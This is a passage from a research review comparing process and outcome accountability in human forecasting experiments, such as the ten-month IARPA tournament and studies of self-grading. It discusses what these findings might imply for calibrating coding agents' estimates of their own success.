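Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that outcome accountability may lower performance and that this may have produced the gap in earlier comparisons. They acknowledge that their own design leaves room for doubt. Everyone earned money for accuracy, so the control group was in effect accountable for outcomes, and the justification group was closer to hybrid accountability. Writing twenty explanations may also have put less pressure on people than the interview that de Langhe's students expected.

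### A drop in confidence that did not last

After each estimate and any justification, participants said how far they thought they were from the correct answer. In both experiments, they expected a larger error when they had just justified an estimate than on the trials before and after. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment. Merely breaking an estimate into parts had no such effect.

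At least part of this drop in confidence was unrelated to how good the judgements were. The computer picked the trials at random, and the request to justify an estimate came only after people had answered, so the justified estimates should have been as accurate as the rest, yet people were less confident in them. Confidence could still have fallen more for the justified estimates that were badly wrong, which would mean that explaining a judgement helps people notice their mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues do not report whether it did, and they analysed confidence only after seeing the main results.

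Lower confidence was probably more realistic. On the new insects in the first experiment, the justification group expected to be off by 3.3 on average, but their measured error was 6.2. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the error measure gives extra weight to large misses.) By then, however, the group was no longer being asked for justifications and was as confident as the control group, which expected to be off by 3.4. If a coding agent reacted the same way, asking it to explain a patch before estimating its chance of success would lower that estimate, as recalibration could, but would not change later ones. This is an inference from people judging insects, and an agent's explanation might reveal real faults in its patch.

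### Too much conformity and too much deviation

Participants in the phone and insect tasks had to find their own method. Organisations often prescribe one, so an examiner of the process can check whether people followed it. In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) studied the errors people make with a prescribed method when learning to predict uncertain events from several cues. Process accountability led people to stick too closely to the prescribed rule, and outcome accountability led them to depart from it too often.

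The rule in a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen illustrates how much accuracy people can lose by departing from a good rule or following a bad one. Participants saw three of a student's grades and guessed whether the student had graduated with honours. The rule was to guess "honours" if at least two grades were A's, and it was right 70% of the time. Suppose someone departs from the rule in 30% of cases, for reasons unrelated to the correct answer. They will be right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, 12 percentage points less than someone who always follows it. If circumstances change and the rule is right only 40% of the time, the person who always follows it will be right in 40% of cases, while the person who sometimes departs from it will be right in 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 46%.

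Patil, Tetlock and Mellers conclude that the better type of accountability depends on how good the rule is, how much of the uncertainty is irreducible, and the norms of the group. In two further studies, norms that focused on the self reduced excessive conformity under process accountability, and norms that focused on others reduced excessive deviation under outcome accountability.

A sensible rule for an agent predicting its own success might be to start from its past success rate on similar tasks. An examiner who insisted on this rule would discourage wild guesses as long as the record was relevant. If the agent moved to an unfamiliar kind of project, insisting on the rule could keep its estimates close to a success rate that no longer applied. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers studied people, so it is unknown whether agents would make these errors.

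### The claim that complex tasks favour outcome accountability

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022), a review written for nurses, offers a stronger version of the task hypothesis. It combined nine experiments from seven articles, with a reported total of 1,080 participants. Overall, the difference favoured outcome accountability by 0.09 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from 0.21 in favour of outcome accountability to 0.03 in favour of process accountability, so neither type had a clear advantage. When the experiments were divided by task complexity, outcome accountability had an advantage of 0.48 standard deviations on complex tasks, and process accountability had an advantage of 0.96 on simple ones.

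Sharon and colleagues attribute this to people's limited attention. Having to account for their process encourages people to look more closely at the information in a simple task, but in a complex task it adds to work that already takes up most of their capacity.

Two doctoral candidates in nursing rated the complexity of each task from 0 to 3 on each of three dimensions: how many actions it requires, how closely the actions must fit together, and how much conditions change during the task. The table gives the total ratings, out of 9, and the sample sizes as printed in the review.

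| Task | Outcome group | Process group | Complexity rating | Classed as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament | 207 | 215 | 3 | Complex |
| Predicting job applicants' performance (abstract thinking) | 39 | 40 | 2 | Complex |
| Predicting job applicants' performance (orderly processes) | 39 | 40 | 1 | Simple |
| Judging job interviews | 80 | 0 | 1 | Simple |
| Generating product ideas | 37 | 36 | 0 | Simple |
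| Negotiating a sales contract | 15 | 15 | 2 | Complex |
| Predicting the popularity of phones | 43 | 44 | 3 | Complex |
| Decision-making simulation, first time | 44 | 46 | 3 | Complex |
| Decision-making simulation, second time | 207 | 215 | 2 | Complex |

No task scored more than 3 out of 9, and the highest-rated simple tasks scored one point below the lowest-rated complex ones. The division also doesn't follow the review's stated rule, under which an average rating of 0 or 1 is simple and 2 or 3 is complex. A total of 3 across three dimensions is an average of 1, so all nine tasks are simple by that rule.

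The phone task's 87 participants match de Langhe's second study, in which about half the students had an additive version of the task and half had one with interacting features. The review treats them all as doing one complex task. Process accountability did better than outcome accountability in the additive version, and the two did not differ in the interacting one, so outcome accountability had no advantage in either. De Langhe and colleagues call a task complex when its features interact, so by their definition the additive version, which the review counts as complex, is simple.

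Some of the sample sizes must be wrong. The table lists the same group sizes for the second simulation as for the forecasting tournament, an unrelated study, and lists nobody in the interview experiment's process group. The printed numbers add up to 1,362, but they would add up to 1,080 if the second simulation had 140 participants. This suggests a copying error in the table, which may or may not have affected the calculations. A reader would have to check the original articles to find out. Either way, the tournament is important because it supplies a large share of the participants in complex tasks, about half if the second simulation had 140 participants and more than a third by the printed figures.

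Also, a lower number means better performance on several of the measures, including the tournament's Brier score, the error in the phone task and the costs in the negotiation. Sharon and colleagues don't mention reversing these scores when they describe the review's method. If they didn't, an advantage for process accountability in the phone task would have counted in the average as an advantage for outcome accountability.

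Even with correct numbers, the experiments' results differ too much for their average to mean much. Reviewers measure such differences with I², the share of the variation between results that chance doesn't explain, and they usually regard 75% as high. I² was 96% for all nine experiments, 92% for those with complex tasks and 84% for those with simple ones, so complexity leaves most of the differences unexplained. The interval around the average is about as narrow as a single experiment with 1,080 people would give, which suggests that it doesn't account for these differences.

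The review also provides little evidence about calibration. It measures performance, such as the number of ideas people produced in one experiment and the costs they incurred in a negotiation in another. Of the nine studies, only the tournament scored people's probabilities. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's experiments would have been more relevant, but the review excludes them because the published article lacks the necessary averages and standard deviations and its authors could not be reached.

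### How far to trust the hypothesis

The phone experiments modestly support the idea that process accountability loses its advantage when features interact. The stronger claim that outcome accountability then becomes better rests mainly on the review by Sharon and colleagues, and some results go against it. Van Rinsum's *How to improve project funding decisions* (2020) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which a focus on process led to better funding decisions than a focus on outcomes. This was a more complex financial task than most in this literature. Sluga predicted that outcome accountability would do better on puzzles that people tend to solve by sudden insight, where careful reasoning can get in the way. The results of several experiments were mixed, with some preliminary support from one of the two types of puzzle.

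The tournament is the best single piece of evidence for the claim, but it ran for far longer than the laboratory experiments, and that difference could explain its result. The quality of the available rules, which mattered in the experiments by Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, could also explain why results differ between tasks.

Complexity is therefore a poor basis for choosing how to hold an agent accountable for its self-predictions. Fixing a bug in a large project is complex, and the signs of success probably interact. For example, a passing test is almost no evidence of success unless it covers the fault. Given the phone results, this interaction would be a reason to expect less from process accountability. But an agent can run the test and read what it covers, whereas the students could use only three features and their memory.

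## A ten-month forecasting tournament that compared process, outcome and combined scoring

Chang and colleagues held forecasters accountable for ten months, while most of the laboratory experiments lasted a single session. Their 1,850 volunteers answered up to 137 questions about world affairs between August 2014 and June 2015, in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US government agency that funds research for the intelligence services. The questions included whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before the new year and whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. Forecasters gave probabilities and written reasons, and could revise them at any time until the answer was known.

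Chang and colleagues randomly assigned the volunteers to outcome, process or hybrid accountability, where "outcome" means the accuracy of the forecast. About a third of the forecasters worked alone and the rest worked in teams of 13. The effects of accountability did not differ detectably between individuals and teams, so the main results combine them.

### How each group earned its score

Everyone first took a 90-minute online course in forecasting. Its advice included looking up how often similar events had happened, revising forecasts as news came in, and reviewing mistakes. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reported that an earlier version of the course had improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%.

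The outcome group learned that only accuracy counted. Its members received a Brier score each time one of their questions closed, about three times a month, along with their average score and rank.

The process group learned that only the quality of their forecasting process counted, and that bad luck on a question could not lower their score. They received a monthly score out of 100, which had two halves:

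- *Behaviour (50 points).* The researchers searched the previous three years of tournament data for habits that had gone with accuracy. They chose the number of forecasts per question, the number of links in each written explanation, the number of clicks on news stories, and the number of explanations the forecaster had marked as especially useful. Forecasters knew the general method but not which habits counted, which made the score harder to inflate.
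- *Ratings by peers (50 points).* Other trained forecasters, who were not competing with the process group, rated the explanations from 1 to 5. They considered how useful an explanation was for their own forecasts and how well it applied the course. They did not see who had written it or what probability went with it. On average, about 11 people rated each explanation.

The hybrid group's score gave equal weight to accuracy and process, and its members received both kinds of feedback.

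### The averaged forecasts and the individual ones

Chang and colleagues calculated the Brier score by adding the squared errors for every possible answer, so their scale runs from 0 to 2. Scores on yes-or-no questions are twice what they would be on the scale used so far, so someone who always says 50% gets 0.5.

For the main comparison, the researchers averaged all the forecasts in a group each day and scored the average. Outcome accountability had the best (lowest) score, 0.28, followed by hybrid accountability at 0.30 and process accountability at 0.33. A group without accountability, on a separate website, scored 0.41. The table also gives the differences between individual forecasters and the share of readings in which an explanation led the reader to change a forecast.

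| Accountability | Brier score of the averaged forecasts | Individual Brier score compared with the outcome group | Readings that led to a changed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | – | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 0.002 better | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 0.018 worse | 10.6% |

The gap between process and outcome accountability was only about a third as large for individual forecasters as for the averaged forecasts. Averaging can explain this, because a group gains more from it when its members disagree more. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 90% and 50%, and it happens. They score 0.02 and 0.50, an average of 0.26, but their average forecast of 70% scores 0.18. The improvement of 0.08 depends only on how far apart the two forecasts were.

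The outcome group's lead over the process group was 0.053 for averaged forecasts and 0.018 for individuals. Averaging seems to have helped the outcome group more because its members disagreed more, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same forecasts. That would fit the laboratory finding that outcome accountability adds scatter. Process forecasters also all received the same examples of good explanations each month, which may have made their forecasts more alike. A user who asks one agent for one estimate doesn't benefit from averaging, so the small individual difference is the better guide.

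Even that difference is uncertain. It was barely statistically significant, and not significant when Chang and colleagues measured accuracy by the absolute gap between forecast and result. Their model allowed for some questions being harder than others, but apparently not for some forecasters being consistently better than others, so it may overstate the precision of the result. An analysis in the article's *Appendix* that counts each forecaster only once shows a clearer gap, about a tenth of a standard deviation, but it compares people who reported using the course's advice equally often. Process forecasters used the advice more, and people who used it more were more accurate, so the overall gap was probably smaller.

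Individual hybrid forecasters showed no detectable difference in accuracy from outcome forecasters throughout the season, even though they could earn only half their points for accuracy and the rest for process.

### A lead that grew

Individual forecasters held accountable for outcomes and those held accountable for process were equally accurate on the earliest questions. The outcome group then became more accurate, with an estimated lead in the model of about 0.04 by the end of the season.

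When forecasts were averaged, the outcome group's lead also grew while a question was open. On an early question, the process group started about 0.02 behind and fell roughly another 0.04 behind by the closing date. The hybrid group started less than 0.01 behind and fell another 0.03 behind. This is a little surprising, because the process score rewarded frequent forecasts, which should have helped people keep up with the news. Perhaps process forecasters revised often but by too little, but Chang and colleagues do not report the size of revisions.

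A growing lead could mean that the outcome group improved or that the process group got worse. The questions changed during the season, so early and late scores are not directly comparable.

### More persuasive explanations

The raters were forecasting the same events, so Chang and colleagues could see whether reading an explanation changed a rater's own forecast. In one example, a forecaster gave a 15% chance that someone would announce a no-fly zone over Syria by March 2015. A rater who had estimated 30% read the reasons and lowered her own forecast to 15%. Nobody announced a no-fly zone, so the change improved her Brier score from 0.18 to 0.045.

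Explanations by process forecasters led to such changes in 10.6% of readings, compared with 8.2% for outcome forecasters. About 85% of all changes were in the right direction, and the average gain in accuracy per change was about the same for all three groups. Process accountability therefore helped readers by changing their minds more often, and each change was worth no more than before. (Whether more persuasive reasons reflect better thinking is a separate question.)

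Process forecasters' explanations were also rated slightly more useful. According to the *Appendix*, this advantage disappeared when the explanations compared were equally long and applied the same number of course ideas. Length and thoroughness may make an explanation better, but forecasters can also easily add them to please a grader.

Forecasters with higher ratings still tended to be more accurate. The correlation between ratings and Brier scores was −0.27 (negative because lower scores are better). In the insect experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues, ratings of people's justifications were almost unrelated to accuracy. The results may differ because the tournament's raters were forecasting the same events and judged whether the reasons helped them.

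In every group, people who reported using the course's advice more were more accurate. Yet process forecasters, who had the strongest incentive to use the advice and used it more diligently, were the least accurate group. One explanation is that good forecasters tend to use such advice anyway, and that rewarding others for using it doesn't give them the same skill. The behaviour score has the same weakness, because the researchers chose its measures using data from years when nobody earned points for clicking on news stories or adding links. An examiner who scores an agent's reasoning by features that used to accompany good estimates could have the same problem.

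### How well the comparison holds up

The comparison with no accountability is the weakest part of the study. The article describes forecasters as randomly assigned to either the unaccountable group or an outcome group on the same separate website, but later describes assignment to the unaccountable group as not random. The unaccountable forecasters also had no training and received no feedback, not even on how their questions turned out. The lack of feedback might explain their poor score. The lack of training probably doesn't, because outcome forecasters in the main tournament scored about the same with training (0.28) as without it (0.27).

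Chang and colleagues estimate that, relative to no accountability, outcome accountability improved forecasting about twice as much as process accountability did. The difference is smaller in the raw scores, where process accountability improved the score from 0.41 to 0.33, about 60% of the improvement under outcome accountability. Neither calculation is reliable, because both compare people recruited in different ways.

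The comparison between outcome, process and hybrid accountability is much stronger because forecasters were randomly assigned to these groups. But the groups also differed in the feedback they received. Outcome forecasters received scores about three times a month, while process forecasters received them only once a month. For the first three months, process forecasters also saw examples of good explanations instead of their own peer ratings, because the researchers were still checking whether the ratings were reliable. The outcome group may therefore have benefited from faster feedback as well as from being scored on outcomes. Slow feedback is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the groups, though, because the gap was larger late in the season, when process forecasters had been receiving ratings for months.

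Two other details could have made the difference look smaller than it was. A sample letter to process forecasters in the *Appendix* contains the words "you will be judged on the accuracy of your forecasts (outcome)", followed by an explanation of the process score. This may be a mistake in the printed copy, but if the real letters contained it, some of the process group may have aimed for accuracy. Also, 39% of all participants had taken part the year before, when forecasters received accuracy scores, so many people in the process group had already practised under outcome accountability.

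Among forecasters working alone, 78% of the process accountability group stayed in the tournament, compared with 86% of the outcome accountability group. The remaining members of the two groups were therefore not perfectly comparable, and it's hard to say which group this favoured.

Chang and colleagues tested only one process score and one hybrid score. Their study is good evidence against that process score, which its designers built with unusual care, but weaker evidence against process accountability in general.

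### Better forecasts or better calibration?

A Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, and Chang and colleagues did not report the two separately. The gap of 0.053 between the averaged forecasts is about 0.027 on a 0-to-1 scale. Poor calibration alone could produce it, for example if every process forecast was 16 percentage points too high (0.16² is about 0.026) and the outcome forecasts were perfectly calibrated. The gap could also arise if both groups were perfectly calibrated but outcome forecasters were better at telling which events would happen.

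In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) separated these effects for other ways of improving forecasts in the same series of tournaments. They found that training improved calibration and discrimination in each of the first two years. Working in teams improved discrimination in both years and calibration in the second.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, divided forecasting errors differently. In their model, bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low, noise is variation that doesn't track events, and information is variation that does. The training's designers wanted to correct biases. But among people working alone, reducing noise improved the Brier score by about 6% and reducing bias improved it by under 1%, while better information made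 no measurable difference. If accountability worked the same way, it could improve an agent's Brier score and leave its overconfidence almost unchanged.

The best direct evidence on calibration comes from the first three years of the tournament. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. They measured confidence as the probability a person gave to the answer that person rated most likely. On average, forecasters were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by 2.1 percentage points. A review of earlier research on other kinds of judgement had found overconfidence of 9 points.

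Moore and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone or in a team, with or without an hour of training in probability.

| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training and teamwork reduced overconfidence in different ways. Among people working alone, training lowered confidence by 1.4 points and raised accuracy by 0.8, so most of the reduction came from lower confidence. Untrained teams were more confident than untrained individuals, but their advantage in accuracy was larger. Teamwork alone reduced overconfidence from 4.3 to 2.8 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Moore and colleagues think forecasters probably felt accountable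 to their teammates as well as to the researchers, but team members also shared information and criticised each other's reasoning, and the experiment can't separate these influences.

The forecasters were well calibrated on average, but they made some large errors. They said they were completely certain in 7.8% of forecasts, and only 84% of those were right. Forecasts made with 95% confidence were right 90% of the time. Certainty was least reliable soon after a question opened. A user who let an agent act without review whenever it reported near-certainty would be relying on the part of the scale where these forecasters were most overconfident.

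Everyone in this analysis received Brier scores and most saw public rankings, but their pay did not depend on accuracy. The results show that people can be well calibrated when they are accountable for accuracy, but not how much accountability contributed, because there was no unscored group for comparison. Moore and colleagues say that their data provide little evidence about the cause.

### Why outcome scoring needs repeated feedback

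A single result is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good, because an event with a 70% chance still fails to happen 30% of the time. A series of results can reveal a consistent error. If an agent's true success rate is p, its observed rate over n comparable tasks typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). If an agent expects to succeed 70% of the time but succeeds 30% of the time, its 40-point error is about twice this chance variation after five or six tasks. A 4-point error, like that of Moore and colleagues' untrained individuals, takes about 600 forecasts to reach the same ratio.

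Chang and colleagues think their tournament suited outcome accountability because it offered many questions with clear answers and regular scores. Outcome forecasters could try different methods and keep those that worked, whereas process forecasters had a reason to keep following the guidelines. The timing supports this account, since the individual groups performed about equally at first and diverged later. Chang and colleagues leave open whether outcome accountability would do as well with fewer opportunities to learn.

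Experiments suggest that the form of feedback matters too. In Benson and Önkal's *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, people made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions, and feedback about their calibration improved it. In a stock-price experiment by Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995), learning the results improved calibration, but forecasting skill improved only when the results were presented in the task's format or people received detailed performance feedback. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, found that feedback on people's performance reduced their overconfidence, while feedback about the subject they were judging improved their discrimination. A running Brier score may therefore correct an agent's general optimism without helping it tell which bugs it can fix.

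Results from the earlier tournament years complicate this argument. Moore and colleagues found that forecasters were well calibrated from the start and that people with two or three years of experience were no better calibrated than newcomers. (Their article is inconsistent about whether calibration improved within a single year.) If repeated scoring were the main source of good calibration, experience should have helped more. Both findings could hold if the outcome group's later advantage came from learning what to look for in the news, which would improve discrimination more than calibration. Chang and colleagues' published scores can't show whether this happened.

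If the argument carries over to agents, telling an agent that its estimates will be scored may have a different effect from giving it the scores. An agent that is told its estimate will be scored for accuracy, but sees no record of earlier results, is in a position like that of forecasters in the first days of the tournament, when outcome accountability gave individuals no advantage over process accountability. An agent that sees the results of its last 50 tasks, or is rewarded for accurate estimates throughout training, is closer to a forecaster late in the season. This is an inference from people predicting world events, such as developments in North Korea's missile programme, which is a different task from predicting one's own success at fixing software.

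## People answering for predictions and decisions about themselves

The tournament's forecasters had no influence over North Korea's missiles, but people who predict their own performance can often help the prediction come true by working harder, or by stopping once they reach the number they gave. They may also avoid a low estimate because it is unflattering. And someone who predicts that a course of action they have already chosen will fail has to admit that choosing it was a mistake.

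Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimated how long they would take to finish academic and other tasks, but did not underestimate other people's times. When predicting their own times, people focused on their plan for the task and neglected their experience with similar tasks. Accountability might correct this error by making people consider that experience, or worsen it by making them more defensive.

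### Grading one's own essay

Sedikides and colleagues had students write a one-page essay on whether the United States should explore Mars, then grade it for clarity, style, logic and other qualities. Before grading, some learned that they would have to explain, justify and defend every grade in a ten-minute conversation with a graduate student who had won writing awards. The others learned that their grades would stay confidential. This was a loose form of process accountability, because the students did not know what the graduate student thought of their essay. Because they had already finished writing, accountability could change the grades but not the effort they put into the essays.

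Accountable students gave themselves lower grades than other students in all four experiments. The difference was small in the first, 6.3 against 6.8 on a nine-point scale. It was much larger in the second, where accountable students gave themselves 7.7 on an eleven-point scale (just below a B) and the others 9.4 (between a B+ and an A−). Accountable students' grades were lower even when the examiner was a high-school student, so deference to an expert can't be the whole explanation.

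The third experiment added students who had to justify their grades in writing but anonymously. They gave themselves an average of 7.9, compared with 7.2 for accountable students whom the examiner could identify and 8.3 for students without accountability. The anonymous group did not differ reliably from the unaccountable one, so having to give reasons was apparently not enough to lower the grades. In the fourth experiment, accountable students who expected a very judgemental examiner gave themselves 6.4, and those who expected a relaxed one gave themselves 7.8.

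Sedikides and colleagues propose that people who expect someone to evaluate them by name start thinking about their weaknesses, and that these thoughts lower the grade they give themselves. Their own evidence for this last step is thin, because they asked about weaknesses only after the grading and the difference between accountable and unaccountable students fell just short of statistical significance. *How does accountability reduce self-enhancement?* reports a follow-up experiment that supports the explanation.

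Nobody else graded the essays, so the lower grades students gave themselves may have been more accurate, too harsh, or just more modest. The design also can't show whether students privately thought less of their work or only claimed less to an examiner. For an agent, the closest equivalent is reviewing its own finished patch. Accountability could also lower the agent's estimate of success, but the lower estimate might only reflect caution.

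### Predicting a task one is about to do

Armor and Sackett (2006), in *Accuracy, Error, and Bias in Predictions for Real Versus Hypothetical Events*, compared predictions with performance. In their first study, 38 students estimated how many of 32 objects they could find on campus in 30 minutes. Half knew they would have to look for the objects. The others thought they were only evaluating the game, and were told they would play it after they had made their predictions. Two more studies, with 75 students each, used 20 difficult verbal questions from a graduate school entrance exam.

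| Task | Did they expect to do it? | Average prediction | Average overestimate | Correlation between prediction and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scavenger hunt | No | 16.7 | 5.8 | 0.44 |
| Scavenger hunt | Yes | 10.3 | −0.8 | 0.76 |
| Test, second study | No | 11.9 | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| Test, second study | Yes | 10.2 | 0.0 | 0.52 |
| Test, third study | No | 14.0 | 4.4 | −0.14 |
| Test, third study | Yes, without learning their score | 12.2 | 2.2 | 0.57 |
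| Test, third study | Yes, and would learn their score | 11.9 | 1.0 | 0.45 |

Expecting to do the task made students' predictions lower and also more informative. The correlations rose, which would not have happened if every estimate had dropped by the same amount. But each student made only one prediction, so the correlations describe how well predictions separated stronger students from weaker ones. A person could know that they are good at vocabulary without knowing which questions they will get wrong, and an agent deciding which bugs to take on needs to know which ones it will fail to fix.

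The two groups performed about equally well, which is evidence against the worry that people's predictions about themselves affect their performance. Students with high expectations fell short of them, and those with modest expectations did not stop early.

The third study varied whether students would ever learn their score, which is closer to accountability for a prediction than only expecting to take the test. One group would mark their own tests. The other would seal their answers in an envelope addressed to the testing company, and neither they nor the experimenter would see the result. Whether students would learn their score made no detectable difference to their predictions or their accuracy. With about 25 students in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. Also, nobody was going to question the students about their predictions, and Armor and Sackett accept that a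 public audience might have mattered more.

They explain the main result by saying that people think about a hypothetical test in general terms, as a measure of their ability, and about a real one in terms of how tired they are and how little time they will have. In a fourth study, 102 students predicted their scores on a test they knew they would not take. Those who imagined taking it there and then predicted 13.6 correct answers, and those who imagined it without a time or place predicted 15.0. Students who had taken the test averaged about 10, so both groups were far too optimistic.

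Half of these students also listed everything that might affect their performance before they predicted it, and the rest did so afterwards. Listing the factors first had no effect on the predictions. Telling an agent to write down the risks before it gives a number may therefore not make its prediction more realistic, although nobody was going to examine the students' lists.

An agent about to start work resembles the students who expected to take the test. But the estimates Kaddour and colleagues collected came from separate agents that were not going to write the patch themselves, which is closer to the hypothetical case. It is an open question whether a language model predicts differently when asked how it *will* do rather than how it *would* do. Armor and Sackett's results are only a reason to test this.

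### Estimates given to an audience or for money

No experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to process or outcome accountability for forecasts of their own completion times or chances of success. The closest is probably *The social implications of planning* (2006), in which people predicted how long a task would take them, either aloud to an experimenter they had already met or anonymously. Only the spoken predictions were too optimistic, and they correlated less strongly with the actual times than the anonymous ones did.

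This is the opposite of the essay result, where being identifiable made people more modest. The difference may be whether people expected to justify themselves. The students grading essays expected someone to challenge every grade, so an inflated one would be awkward to defend. Someone who tells a familiar experimenter that they will finish in ten minutes makes a good impression immediately, and nobody asks for their reasons. If so, adding an audience that doesn't ask for justification could make self-predictions worse, but this is a guess based on two very different tasks.

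*An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* concludes from earlier experiments that paying people for accurate predictions makes them less optimistic about completion times, while paying them to finish quickly makes them more optimistic. In the terms used for agents, outcome accountability for forecast accuracy improved the forecasts, and outcome accountability for task success made them worse. Of all the findings on people, this one applies most directly to agents, because many agents are rewarded only for completing their task but are also asked for an estimate.

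Even paying people for accuracy may not produce honest estimates. A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy only for someone who cares about nothing but the score. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* found that people who were paid for reporting beliefs about themselves stated values 18% above what they believed, because they liked betting on themselves to do well and disliked betting on themselves to do badly. Someone who forecasts their own failure under a scoring rule is making the second kind of bet.

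### Betting on one's own ability

*Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (Protte, 2025) describes an experiment from *Overconfident* (Hoelzl and Rustichini, 2005) in which people chose between betting on themselves and betting on chance. Participants saw two sample questions from a vocabulary test and then voted on how to award a bonus. Either the half of the group that scored better on the test would win it, or each person would roll a die and win on a 4, 5 or 6. The option with more votes applied to everyone in the group. Someone who wants the money should vote for the test only if they expect to finish in the top half, so if more than half of the participants vote for it, the group looks overconfident.

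Hoelzl and Rustichini varied whether the test was easy or difficult and whether the bonus was real or imaginary. Most people voted for the test in every condition except the one with a difficult test and a real bonus, where only 39% did. Bet On It's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* takes this as evidence that real stakes make people give up flattering beliefs and even underrate themselves.

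Protte repeated Hoelzl and Rustichini's condition with a difficult test and real money, but online and with word analogies instead of vocabulary, and got the opposite result. In two versions of the lottery, 74% and 72% of participants voted for the test. They also expected to beat the group's average by about a point and overestimated their own scores by about the same amount. But Protte's test was probably easier, since participants answered 12.8 of the 20 questions correctly, compared with about 7 on Hoelzl and Rustichini's difficult test and 16 on their easy one. Protte also had no group with an imaginary bonus, so the new data can't show how real money affected the vote. The original effect is uncertain and may depend on people finding the test very hard.

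Even if the effect is real, it concerns rank, and an agent's chance of fixing a bug doesn't depend on how other agents would do. People's confidence in their rank and in their score often move in opposite directions. As Protte notes, earlier research found that on difficult tasks people tend to overestimate their score but rank themselves too low. Armor and Sackett's second study shows how misleading rank can be. Students who expected to take the test predicted their scores almost perfectly but put themselves at the 42nd percentile of their university, on average. Those who didn't expect to take it put themselves at the 51st percentile, which looks realistic, but overestimated their scores by 2.5 questions.

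The bonus was a form of outcome accountability for success. Like the one-dollar contracts, the vote shows only whether a person's estimate is above or below 50%.

### Staying with a failing decision

Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it themselves. Simonson and Staw (1992) tested ways of reducing it. People who were accountable for their decision process later invested less in their failing choice, while those accountable for the outcome, meaning the success of the investment, tended to invest more. *Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* reports that Simonson and Staw attributed the benefit of process accountability to greater vigilance and better decision-making. Outcome accountability may have the opposite effect because a person who answers only for the final result sees further investment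 as the only way left to rescue it.

This result would strongly support process accountability in agents if it were reliable. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one replication attempt, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021), and records it as failed. They followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible and found no effect of either kind of accountability. They also found no effect in a second experiment with a stronger version of accountability.

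Escalation itself is hard to reproduce. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) reports an attempt to repeat Staw's 1976 experiment, which first demonstrated it, but the 365 participants put more money into the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's result. If people do not reliably escalate in these experiments, accountability has little escalation to reduce, and Simonson and Staw's finding should have almost no influence on how people choose to supervise an agent.

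In a study by Markman and Tetlock, participants made investments that clearly succeeded, clearly failed, nearly failed or nearly succeeded. Compared with people accountable only for results, those accountable for their process put less money into investments that had nearly failed and more into those that had nearly succeeded. They were also less satisfied with their decisions when an investment had succeeded but nearly failed. Process accountability seems to have made them consider how a result came about, not just the result itself. A coding agent whose patch passes the tests only after a lucky change would benefit from the same habit, because one pass is poor evidence that its next patch will work.

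### How far an agent resembles these people

Pride and reputation explain much of the distortion in people's forecasts about themselves, and there is no good reason to assume that a language model has either. The essay experiments are therefore the hardest to apply to models, because the effect disappeared when students were anonymous. If a model lowered its estimates after a prompt said that an examiner would identify it and judge it harshly, it might only be imitating how people write in that situation.

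Commitment is easier to compare between people and agents, because an agent's context contains its earlier choices and its reasons for them, and these could influence a later estimate without anything like pride. An experimenter can remove this influence from an agent, though not from a person, by giving the finished patch to a fresh copy of the model that has no record of writing it. But the 92% estimate for the failed patch in Kaddour and colleagues' example came from a separate agent of this kind, so commitment can't be the only source of an agent's overconfidence.

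The tasks also differ. Most of these people made one forecast about an unfamiliar game or test, whereas an agent may try to fix hundreds of similar bugs. Showing the agent its past results may not be enough to improve its predictions, though, if it neglects them the way the people studied by Buehler and colleagues neglected their own past experience.

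## Language models predicting their own success, with and without a cost for failure

Research on language models' predictions about themselves began with short questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, before proposing an answer. The models did this well, and their estimates rose when the prompt contained a relevant document or a hint. Their calibration was worse on new kinds of task, which is a problem for an agent that often works on unfamiliar projects.

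In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict their behaviour rather than their success, for example whether their continuation of a number sequence would be even or odd. Without special training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. When Llama 70B and GPT-4o were both trained on the same examples of Llama 70B's behaviour, Llama 70B predicted that behaviour better than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points. Binder and colleagues took this as evidence of introspection, meaning access to facts about oneself that an outsider can't learn from the same data. The training failed for behaviour that involves long outputs, such as writing a story, and an agent's attempt to fix a bug also involves a long output.

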